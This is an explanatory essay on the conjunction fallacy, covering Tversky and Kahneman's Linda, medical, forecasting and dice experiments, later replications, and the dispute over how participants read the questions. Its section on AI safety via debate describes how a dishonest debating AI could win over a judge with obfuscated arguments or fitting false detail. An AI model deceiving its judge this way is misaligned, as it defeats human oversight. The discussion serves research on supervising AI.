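# The conjunction fallacy and the persuasive power of coherent detail

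## Why a more detailed account is less probable

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than B when comparing the two directly. "A and B" can't be more probable, because every case in which both hold is also a case in which B holds. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found the mistake among both students and doctors. In their most famous example, most people thought a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

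The fallacy matters outside the laboratory because people usually encounter a claim as part of a longer story, such as a lawyer's reconstruction of a crime or a forecaster's scenario. Each added detail lowers the probability that the whole story is true, or at best leaves it unchanged, yet a detail that fits often makes the story more convincing. The fallacy also matters for AI safety because debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, relies on a judge to choose between rival arguments.

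### The alarm case

Suppose a warehouse alarm failed one night and two people disagree about why. One says a hurried technician changed the battery at 9:40 pm and left a connector loose. The other says there is about a 60% chance that a power fault caused it, and that the log is inconclusive.

The core claim is the answer without its supporting details. For the speaker who blames the technician, it is that a loose connector disabled the alarm. The account is the core claim plus all those details, here the technician, the battery, the hurry and the time. The speaker who suspects a power fault has given a hedged answer, meaning that the speaker admits uncertainty or leaves several possibilities open.

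The conjunction rule is the law that "A and B" can never be more probable than B alone, given the same evidence:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The proof needs nothing more than the inclusion of one class in another. Think of every way the night could have gone that fits the evidence so far. In some of these the connector was loose. In some of those, a technician had loosened it while changing the battery; in the rest it worked loose through vibration, or nobody had ever tightened it properly. Every night with a botched battery change of this kind is therefore a night with a loose connector, but not the other way round. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen. None of these is negative, so the narrower class cannot have the larger sum. In symbols:

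P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

The last term is never negative. "A and B" is as probable as B only when that term is zero, meaning B has no chance of happening without A.

The proof assumes nothing about how A and B are related. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, the rule holds even when the two are not independent, that is, when learning one would change the probability of the other. This can be hard to accept when one detail supports another. Hurried technicians do leave connectors loose, so a loose connector is more probable given a hurried battery change than without one. But the hurried battery change is itself part of what the speaker asserts, and it could be false. The rule also holds outside standard probability theory, in several rival systems for representing uncertain belief, including possibility theory.

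Two reasonable people might put the probability of a loose connector at 0.1 and 0.4, and the conjunction rule does not determine which figure is right. Under the rule, though, neither person can rate the more detailed account above their own figure for the core claim without being inconsistent.

Suppose that the judge, meaning the person or model that decides whom to believe, puts the loose connector at 0.25. Given a loose connector, the judge puts the chance that it came from a technician's battery change at 0.5. Given both of those, the chance that the technician was in a hurry and did the work at 9:40 pm is 0.4. The probability of the account is the product:

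0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05

So the account has a probability of 0.05, while the loose connector has a probability of 0.25. The other 0.20 covers nights on which the connector came loose in some other way or at some other time, and on those nights the speaker is right about the cause but wrong about the details. Comparing the 0.05 with the 0.60 for a power fault would also be unfair, because the hedging speaker has not named a circuit breaker or a minute, and adding those details would lower the 0.60. If the alarm had a single cause, the proper comparison is 0.25 against 0.60, with 0.15 left for all other causes.

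An account becomes less probable as details are added, even when each detail is likely. If each detail is 90% probable given the earlier ones, two details are together 81% probable and four are about 66% probable. All of six details are about 53% probable, only slightly more likely to be true than false. A seventh lowers the probability to about 48%.

People seem not to notice this decline. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. That bet wins 48% of the time, yet most participants preferred it to a single draw from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet wins 52% of the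 time. The proposed explanation is that people anchor on the probability of one draw and adjust it too little. The wrong choices lowered the chance of winning by only about two percentage points. Still, the results suggest that people can overrate a long conjunction even when its parts do not form a coherent story.

Like the bet on at least one red marble, the hedged answer about the alarm can be right in several ways. "A power fault" covers a tripped breaker, a damaged cable, a failed supply from the street and other causes. Each may be improbable, but their probabilities add up, and someone who pictures only one of them will underestimate the total.

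### Plausibility and representativeness

Plausibility is how believable someone finds an account, which is different from how probable the account is. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A model of plausibility*, treat it as fit with prior knowledge. A highly plausible scenario has many sources of corroboration, a simple explanation and little conjecture. In their example, a balloon lands on a pin and bursts. The listener infers that the pin burst the balloon, and past experience of balloons and sharp objects makes the scenario easy to accept. The technician's hurry may similarly make the account easier to accept by giving a familiar reason for the loose connector.

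Representativeness is how well an outcome matches one's picture of the person, process or situation that would produce it. Representative outcomes are often frequent too, but Tversky and Kahneman showed that people can tell the two properties apart. In one group of Stanford undergraduates, 68% said that it was more representative of a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In another group, 78% said that more female Stanford students weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. The narrow range is closer to the picture of a typical student, even though it contains fewer students.

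Adding detail can make an account more plausible, or more representative, while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an attorney who fills in guesses about unknown facts, such as a motive. The guesses may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, but each one is another claim that must be true for the whole account to be true.

### Three questions about one account

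It would be a mistake to conclude that a judge should simply mark a speaker down for giving details. That conclusion runs together three questions:

- How probable is the whole account?
- How probable is the core claim, once this speaker has told this account?
- How probable is the core claim, once somebody has checked a detail?

The conjunction rule only compares the probability of a whole account with the probabilities of its parts. Given the same evidence, the story of the hurried technician is no more probable than the claim that a connector was loose. With the numbers above, the story has a probability of 0.05 and the loose connector 0.25.

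Hearing the account gives the judge new evidence, which is that this speaker chose to tell this story. Its effect on the core claim depends on how much likelier the speaker was to tell the story if the connector really was loose than if it was not. If the speaker was twice as likely to tell it when the connector was loose, the probability of the core claim rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If the speaker was equally likely to tell it either way, the probability stays at 0.25. If the judge thinks such a polished story more often comes from someone covering up another cause, so that it is only half as likely when the connector was loose, the probability falls to about 0.14. The conjunction rule cannot determine which case applies, because it compares two claims on the same evidence, while the judge is comparing one claim before and after new evidence. The rule still applies after the telling, so if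 the core claim is now at 0.40, the full account cannot be above 0.40.

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, begin from the common-sense view that a story's coherence gives at least some reason to believe it. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which the judge is unsure whether a source is reliable. A likely statement raises the judge's trust in the source, and some of that trust carries over to an unlikely statement from the same source. The judge can then reasonably believe a report of both statements more than a report of the unlikely one alone. This does not break the conjunction rule, because the two reports are different evidence.

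Checking a detail changes the evidence in another way, and often by more. Suppose that the judge finds a work sheet showing that a technician changed the battery that evening. On the numbers above, such a visit had a probability of 0.5 if the connector was loose (assuming that any battery change on such a night was what loosened it). Say that it had a probability of 0.1 if the alarm failed for some other reason. The core claim then goes from 0.25 to:

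(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.625

This makes the core claim more probable than the power fault. The probability of the full account also rises, from 0.05 to 0.25, but stays well below that of the core claim because the hurry and the exact time are still unconfirmed. If the judge had found that nobody touched the battery, the probability of the core claim would have fallen to about 0.16 and that of the full account to zero. A detail that anyone can check therefore puts the speaker at risk of being proved wrong, and it supports the core claim only if the check confirms it.

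Checking a detailed claim can seem to break the rule that added detail never makes a claim more probable. In the comments under Yudkowsky (2007), *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy, a reader named Hastings gave a very long number and asked how likely it was to have a factor beginning with the digit 2. Hastings then named such a factor. Finding a factor of such a number is slow, but a computer can confirm a named one by division in seconds. So a careful reader might doubt the general statement at first and then be almost certain of the general and specific statements together. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, replied that the division had added a third piece of information. Both the general statement and the pair are certain once the result is known, but until then the pair is no more probable than the general statement. Kennaway is right about the rule, but Hastings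 had noticed that a specific claim can be much easier to verify than a vague one, which matters to anyone judging claims.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to assess directly. Two systems receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. The judge may know far less than either debater. Later researchers have also used weaker AI models as judges.

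The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical matter to be tested in each setting. In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the debaters think will decide the answer, not everything relevant to the choice. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe the same process as zooming in on individual flaws in an opponent's argument until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. In the alarm case, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether a work sheet for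 that evening exists, which the judge could check.

One debater may be able to easily build a dishonest argument that the other cannot refute with reasonable effort, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater with a false answer could also win by surrounding it with fitting details while an honest opponent admits to being unsure. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could win any debate by declaring the question too hard.

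The evidence on whether debate helps judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a stronger AI model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten judgments wrong on questions with only two options. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers instead. When AI models were the judges, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

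## The experiments that found the effect

Tversky and Kahneman put dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people. Each problem paired a class of events with a smaller class inside it, which they chose to match a description better or come to mind more easily. In one of the simplest, which has no story, some students had a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", while others had a minute to list seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the students listed an average of 6.4 "ing" words and only 2.9 words for the wider class. Other students estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain. Their median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the wider class.

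Most of the problems are about people and events. In these, an added detail made a statement seem more probable because it either fitted participants' impression of a person or supplied a cause or motive for an event.

### Details that fit a person

The Linda problem starts with a short sketch of a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. A companion sketch describes Bill, who is 34, intelligent but unimaginative, and rather lifeless. At school he was strong in mathematics and weak in the humanities. Eight statements follow each sketch. The statements about Linda include that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. Those about Bill include that he is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and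 that both are true.

Before turning to probability, Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students how closely Linda and Bill resembled the typical member of each group. For Linda, 85% ranked the feminist above the feminist bank teller and the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. For Bill, 87% gave the matching order. These answers are reasonable because resemblance does not have to follow the conjunction rule. Adding feminism to Linda's job makes the description more like her, just as adding eyebrows to a simple drawing of a face makes it more like another face with eyebrows.

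Other participants then ranked the statements by probability. In a direct test, each person ranked all eight statements, including both "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". In an indirect test, one group saw the combined statement without its separate parts, and another group saw the parts without the combined statement. Only a direct test can reveal the conjunction fallacy, in which a person ranks the combined statement above one of its parts. When that pattern appears only across two groups, it is called a conjunction error, because no single person has contradicted themselves.

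The participants differed widely in their knowledge of statistics. The undergraduates had no background in the subject. An intermediate group of graduate and medical students had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school had taken several advanced courses. In the direct test of the Linda problem, 89% of the undergraduates, 90% of the intermediate group and 85% of the doctoral students committed the fallacy. The figures for the Bill problem were 92%, 86% and 83%.

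The researchers had expected people to do better in the direct test, where they could notice that one statement repeated another with something added, but they did not. In both the direct and indirect tests, the undergraduates gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller an average of 4.4, where 1 was the most probable.

The probability rankings also closely followed the resemblance rankings. The correlation between the two sets of average ranks was .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda, where 1 would be a perfect match. A high correlation alone doesn't show an error, since things that resemble a type are often more likely to belong to it. But a combined statement can rank above one of its parts in resemblance and never in probability, so the two rankings should have differed there, and for most people they did not. Because the averages come from different groups of participants,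 they don't show how any one person reached an answer.

To make the comparison as plain as they could, Tversky and Kahneman then gave 142 undergraduates the sketch of Linda and only two options, "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The second seemed more probable to 85% of them. Another 58 students read an argument for each answer. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist. The second argument convinced 65% of them. When 60 students chose which statement to bet on for a possible $10, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller.

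Training in statistics did help when the two statements were easy to notice. On a nine-point probability scale, 82% of undergraduates broke a basic rule of probability by rating "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Among 64 social science graduate students who had all taken several statistics courses, 36% still made this error.

Expertise in the subject being judged gave less protection. In one medical problem, a 55-year-old woman has a pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lung) ten days after a gallbladder operation. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Two groups of practising internists, 103 in all, ranked possible symptoms in problems like this one. Their lists included the unusual symptom both alone and paired with a typical one, and the instructions reminded them that a patient could have more than one of the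 conditions listed. Across five problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone, with a range of 73% to 100%. In a later discussion, 24 other doctors who had made the same mistake did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

The effect also appeared in sport and gambling, where people are used to thinking about chance. In October 1980, a few months after the tennis player Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked how likely various outcomes would be if he reached the 1981 final. Of them, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Winning the match fit their picture of Borg better than losing a set did, so adding the win made the outcome seem more likely.

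The gambling problem used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence turned up, the shorter one did too. Still, the longer one contains a larger share of green, so it looks more like the product of a mostly green die. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose it, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet. Argument worked much better here than in the Linda problem. When a separate group read the case for each sequence, 76% accepted the correct one.

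In another problem, participants read about a policeman described as prone to violence. They thought it more likely, relative to a fixed set of other possibilities, that he was involved in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was involved in the heroin trade. The assault doesn't explain why he would sell heroin, but it made the whole allegation sound more like the man in the description.

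### Details that supply a cause or motive

In the alarm case, by contrast, the technician's hurry gives a reason for the loose connector. It cannot match a personality, because nobody has described the technician's character.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a question about Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. They asked 115 students which statement was more probable: that Mr. F. had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second. Nothing about Mr. F. suggested old age, but heart attacks are more common among older men.

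A second version removed that connection by giving the age to an unrelated man, Mr. G. Students now chose between Mr. F. having had a heart attack and Mr. F. having had a heart attack and Mr. G. being over 55. The share choosing the longer statement fell to 29%. Mr. G. was as likely as Mr. F. to be over 55, so the likelihood of the added detail alone cannot explain the drop.

But the change also made the longer statement less probable. Suppose that 10% of the men had had a heart attack, that 80% of those men were over 55, and that 30% of all the men were over 55. The probability of the longer statement would then be 8% when both facts concern Mr. F., but only 3% when the age belongs to Mr. G. The shorter statement, at 10%, would therefore lead by a wider margin in the second version, which may have made the correct answer easier to find. The experiment supports the causal explanation but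 does not show that the lost connection produced the whole fall.

Adding a motive can have a similar effect. A group of 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered but somewhat secretive owner of an import-export company who had once been convicted of smuggling and was again under investigation. They ranked the probability of several conclusions the police might reach. For half of them, one conclusion was that Mr. P. had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Students considered the version with the motive slightly more probable, giving it an average rank of 2.90, against 3.17 for the version without it. The difference is clearer when each version is compared with another item on the list, that Mr. P. was a drug addict. Half of the students who read the version with the motive thought the killing more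 likely than drug addiction, compared with only 23% of those who read the version without it.

The statement that Mr. P. killed someone covers killings to silence a witness, out of revenge or in self-defence. But readers may not think of any of these motives, and without one it is hard to imagine a mild-mannered man killing anyone. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more probable if the motive reasonably explains the act, seems fairly likely in its own right, and doesn't come to mind when people hear about the act alone.

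In April 1982, they also asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Some estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. That July, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered similar questions. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. The averages below are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating the result.

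| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for the outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowning more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| A complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in US oil consumption | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

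Adding an invasion to the diplomatic break more than tripled the forecasters' probability estimate. Adding a price rise to the fall in oil consumption had a smaller effect. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so mentioning the price rise told them less that was new. This agrees with the third condition for motives.

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together. Relations between the two countries probably would have collapsed after an invasion of Poland, and that high probability pulls up the estimate for the whole scenario, even though the invasion itself was unlikely. On this view, people anchor on the wrong number, as they may also do in the marble bets, rather than deliberately answering a different question.

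### Judging one version at a time

Separate groups judged the detailed and bare versions of the forecasting questions, so no forecaster broke the conjunction rule by ranking a scenario above one of its own parts. For somebody interested in how people judge stories, this result is probably more important than the Linda result. A person who hears only the detailed version must think of the bare version before applying the conjunction rule, and few occasions prompt anyone to do that.

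In the indirect tests, doctoral students in decision science did no better than undergraduates with no training. Statistical knowledge made a difference only in the most transparent direct tests, when people saw both statements and the relation between them was obvious. Tversky and Kahneman therefore thought that giving the statements to separate groups may show more realistically how people reason in everyday life. They pointed out that even a sophisticated judge would find it very hard to make sure that no narrower version of an event would have seemed more probable. A reliable method would be to break every event into all the separate ways it could happen and add up their probabilities, but this is rarely practical for a doctor, a court or a business.

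The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out another advantage of using separate groups: forecasters who saw only the statement about a diplomatic break had no reason to read it as a break without an invasion.

The forecasters who read about Poland may have been reasonable to give a higher estimate, because they learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may not have considered. But under the conjunction rule, a forecaster who gives the invasion and the break together 0.47% must give the break, with or without an invasion, at least 0.47%. If that estimate is right, the other group's 0.14% was too low. The experiment cannot show whether one group overrated the detailed scenario or the other underrated the break. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both, and regarded conjunction errors as a symptom of a wider tendency to misjudge probability according to how representative or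 easy to imagine an event is.

The remark about attorneys who strengthen a case with guesses draws on this tendency. Tversky and Kahneman thought political analysts could improve their scenarios in the same way, by adding plausible causes and representative consequences. They quoted Pooh-Bah in the comic opera *The Mikado*, who defends invented details as lending "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". Both the prosecution and the defence can use the technique. A plausible story of how somebody else might have killed the victim may persuade a jury that there is reasonable doubt. This use is legitimate because the story can show that another explanation is possible, but it becomes misleading when the jury judges how likely the story is by how easy it is to picture.

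### When added detail does not help

An extra detail does not always make a statement seem more probable. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than either "feminist" or "bank teller". The combined statement was the same length as before, but without the philosophy degree and the demonstrations, nothing in the description matched the detail about feminism.

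Details that clash also lower the judged probability. People thought it quite likely that Bill was bored by music, but they ranked "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less probable than either part. Similarly, people think a student is more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics, or in the bottom half in both, than in the top half in one and the bottom half in the other. These judgments can't be computed from how likely each part seems alone, because people also respond to how well the parts go together.

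A large replication has since found both the Linda effect and a case in which it disappears. In the preregistered study *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,032 people online and randomly assigned them to separate groups. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The average answers were 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. Each participant judged only one description of Linda, and comparing the groups shows a large conjunction error, with the narrower class judged almost twice as big as the class containing it.

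The same participants also read about James, the son of a musician and a painter, who dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. The researchers expected people to overrate "Republicans and artists", but the average estimate was 15.2, compared with 18.4 for Republicans alone. One possible reason is that James's sketch suggested an artist less strongly than Linda's suggested a feminist. Participants thought that 58 in 100 people like Linda would be feminists, but that only 36 in 100 people like James would be artists. They also found it less surprising that James would be a Republican than that Linda would be a bank teller. This would agree with the idea that the added detail has to fit the description well, although Chandrashekar and colleagues proposed that explanation after seeing the James result.

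They also asked about the general population, with no sketch. The conjunction error disappeared when they asked about women, as the 1983 results would suggest, but reappeared when they asked about people overall, with average estimates of 8.6% for bank tellers and 11.0% for feminist bank tellers. This is weak evidence, because the same participants estimated that about 21% of women and 10% of men were bank tellers, which is impossible if bank tellers make up under 9% of everybody.

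The fallacy may also be less common in direct tests than it once was. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) gave three sketches to 82 psychology students in Britain, who rated each statement from 0 to 100. The fallacy appeared in 37% of students for Linda, 34% for Bill and 22% for a newer character called Ollie, far below the rates of 1983. The difference could reflect the rating format, or psychology students may already know the Linda problem. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The same researchers had earlier found that adults made more of these mistakes after reading background information about a character than without it.

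Their results also show that an added detail can mislead people even when it isn't part of a story. In one game, a single player had a 25% chance of drawing the winning colour from a bag of poker chips. The opposing team had one player with the same 25% chance and another with a 75% chance, and both had to draw the colour. The team's chance was therefore about 19%, yet 60% of the students thought it was more likely to win than the single player. When both team members had a 25% chance, the team's chance was only 6%, and 31% of the students still thought it was more likely to win. An added condition apparently misleads more people when it is likely by itself, although the team's lower chance in the second game also made the right answer easier to see. Students who made more mistakes with the chips tended to make more with the sketches, but the correlation was weak, at .24. Resemblance to a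 person is unlikely to fully explain both kinds of mistake.

These percentages don't measure how often people overrate detailed accounts in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the mistake and warned that the results were not an unbiased estimate of how common it is. The rate varied greatly even within their own work. For example, it fell sharply in some versions that asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

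### Irrelevant details

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones, which suggests that the amount of detail alone isn't what persuades people. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe how people in those experiments predicted the college grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People made strong predictions from the hours alone, but their predictions moved towards the average when they also learned something useless, such as the number of plants the student kept. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

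The task differs from the Linda problem because the plants are a fact that people receive before making a prediction, while Linda's feminism is part of the statement whose probability they judge. A useless fact should not change a prediction. People can make opposite errors in the two tasks, giving too much credit to a claim with a fitting detail and too little weight to good evidence presented with irrelevant facts.

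Representativeness is one explanation for both mistakes. Two things seem more similar the more features they share, but features they don't share make them seem less similar. A student who studies three hours a week closely matches the picture of someone with poor grades. The match is weaker if the student also plays tennis and keeps plants, because those details are not part of the picture. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* instead attributes part of the effect to the rules of everyday conversation. Listeners usually assume that what people tell them is relevant, so they try to use the detail about the plants in their judgment.

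In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, asking people to justify their judgments did not fix the problem. The researchers chose details that at least 80% of people in a preliminary test had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as the student being cheerful or playing tennis a few times a month. Participants who had to justify their predictions diluted their predictions more than those who did not. They also responded more strongly to extra information that was relevant. Accountability made them use more of the information but did not make them better at judging which of it was useful. The experiment had only ten people in each condition.

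Later evidence on dilution is mixed. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grade task with 796 participants and a plan registered in advance, and found no dilution. They concluded that the effect is less robust than earlier researchers had claimed. But *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant information made people's judgments of both good and bad characters less extreme, and that the effect was more robust for the bad ones. Dilution may depend on the kind of judgment and on which irrelevant facts the researchers choose.

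Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, give a reason why the choice of irrelevant facts would matter. In two experiments, they varied how typical these facts were of the person's group. Depending on their typicality, the facts could weaken a prediction, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. On this account, the original experiments found dilution because their irrelevant facts made the person a less typical member of the group.

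The evidence suggests that a detailed account appeals to people because its details fit, not because there are many of them. The dilution effect is the weakest support for this, because the large replication failed. The 1983 comparisons are stronger because each keeps the number of details the same and changes how they relate to everything else. In one, feminism appears with or without Linda's history. In another, old age belongs either to the man with the heart attack or to a stranger. For the speaker who blames the technician, mentioning the hurry should help more than mentioning the colour of the technician's van, which explains nothing.

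## Whether people misread the question

Some psychologists think that most people who rank the feminist bank teller above the bank teller have made no mistake. In their view, participants gave a sensible answer to a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, set out this objection at length. It draws on three claims about everyday language:

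- "Probable" has several meanings, and some of them, such as "plausible", don't have to follow the conjunction rule.
- "Linda is a bank teller", read next to a statement that she is a bank teller and a feminist, suggests that she is not a feminist.
- "And" doesn't always pick out the cases in which both things are true.

Anyone who reads the question in one of these ways can prefer the longer statement without contradiction. Researchers disagree about how many people read it that way.

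Hertwig and Gigerenzer focus mainly on the word "probable". They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. Participants expect the description of Linda to help them compare the two statements, but it can't if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, because the conjunction rule gives the same answer whoever Linda is. They therefore look for a meaning that makes the description useful, such as "plausible" or "believable".

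Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes misunderstand the question. In one of their earlier studies, most people said a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. Perhaps these people took "teacher" to exclude physical education teachers, much as "animal" often excludes insects. The researchers suggested distinguishing misunderstandings from fallacies by how people respond to an explanation. People who misread the question will say they knew the right answer all along, while people who committed a fallacy will admit an error of reasoning they would probably have repeated. Tversky and Kahneman thought their discussions with participants pointed to real fallacies. But one student, after accepting the conjunction rule, told them "I thought you only asked for my opinion", which is much what Hertwig and Gigerenzer would expect.

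### The meaning of "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them committed the fallacy. The students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant whose German was too weak to understand it. The researchers classed only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases as mathematical. Twelve of the 15 who had committed the fallacy gave no mathematical paraphrase.

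People evidently use the word "probability" loosely. But the most common paraphrase was "possibility", and ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" is still a mistake under that reading. If it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it must be possible that she is a bank teller, and the conjunction rule holds for degrees of possibility too. The students explained the word after ranking the statements, so some may have been describing how they had reached their answers.

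A second experiment gives the objection better support. If people avoid the mathematical meaning because they want to use the description of Linda, they should adopt it more readily after using the description for another task. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students in Salzburg to rate how well Linda matched their idea of each group before ranking the statements by probability. The fallacy rate was 59% among these students and 88% among those who only ranked the statements. Among students who thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. The researchers could not explain why thinking aloud made the difference so much larger. The recordings also show that some students ranked the statements correctly for the wrong reason. Of the 16 students who thought aloud, rated Linda first and ranked the feminist bank teller last, 5 mentioned that one class contains the other, while 7 reasoned that nobody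 could be both a bank teller and a feminist.

Another test of the claim is to leave out the word "probable", as Tversky and Kahneman did with their $10 bet on Linda. The fallacy rate was 56%, compared with 85% when students chose the more probable statement. Some of that drop may have another cause, because a bet also encourages people to think about when each option would pay.

The dice bet removes more of the possible ambiguities. It has no personality sketch and uses neither "probable" nor "and", yet 65% of the students playing for real money chose the longer sequence. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that students may have thought only the numbers of red and green faces mattered, not their order. On that reading the longer option is the better bet, because four reds and two greens in six rolls have a probability of 0.082, while four reds and one green in five rolls have a probability of 0.041.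 If order matters, the longer sequence is a third less likely than the shorter one at any given starting point (4/729 against 2/243). But the instructions said that the sequence had to appear "on successive rolls of the die". Most of the students who read an order-based argument for the shorter sequence also accepted it, so they could follow the intended reading.

*On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) combined bets with statements in which "and" could only mean that both parts were true. The fallacy was as common among people who bet as among people who judged probability.

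The objection also predicts fewer errors when a problem contains little personal description, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer confirmed this. The fallacy rate was 63% in the health-survey problem about Mr. F. and 58% in an updated tennis problem about Boris Becker, against 88% for Linda. But most people still got the health and tennis problems wrong, even though, by Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own reasoning, people have little reason to avoid the mathematical meaning in them.

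### The meaning of "bank teller"

The second claim applies most clearly when people choose between two statements. A choice between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" is odd unless the options exclude each other, so people may assume they do. Tversky and Kahneman used their nine-point rating scale to avoid this, because rating both a class and a part of it is normal. The fallacy rate was still 82%.

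They then changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, and only 16% rated her as less likely. Three separate groups each rated one statement, and the average ratings were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". The first two statements cover the same possibilities, so the mention of feminism alone seems to have raised the rating. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that some students took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned slightly towards feminism.

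Other researchers tried to rule out the "not a feminist" reading in different ways. Hertwig and Gigerenzer collected their results, which vary widely:

| Change to the problem | Fallacy rate before | Fallacy rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "regardless of whether or not she is also active" in the movement | 77% | 56% |
| Adding "bank teller who is not a feminist" as another option for Linda | 80% | 77% |
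| Making the equivalent change to the Bill problem | 77% | 49% |
| Saying Linda "may or may not be active", and asking about her life in ten years | 75% | 21% |

The largest fall came from a study that changed two things at once, so it's hard to say what caused the fall. Adding the "not a feminist" option should be an especially good test, since people have little reason to give "bank teller" a meaning that another option already has. The added option made almost no difference for Linda but a large one for Bill.

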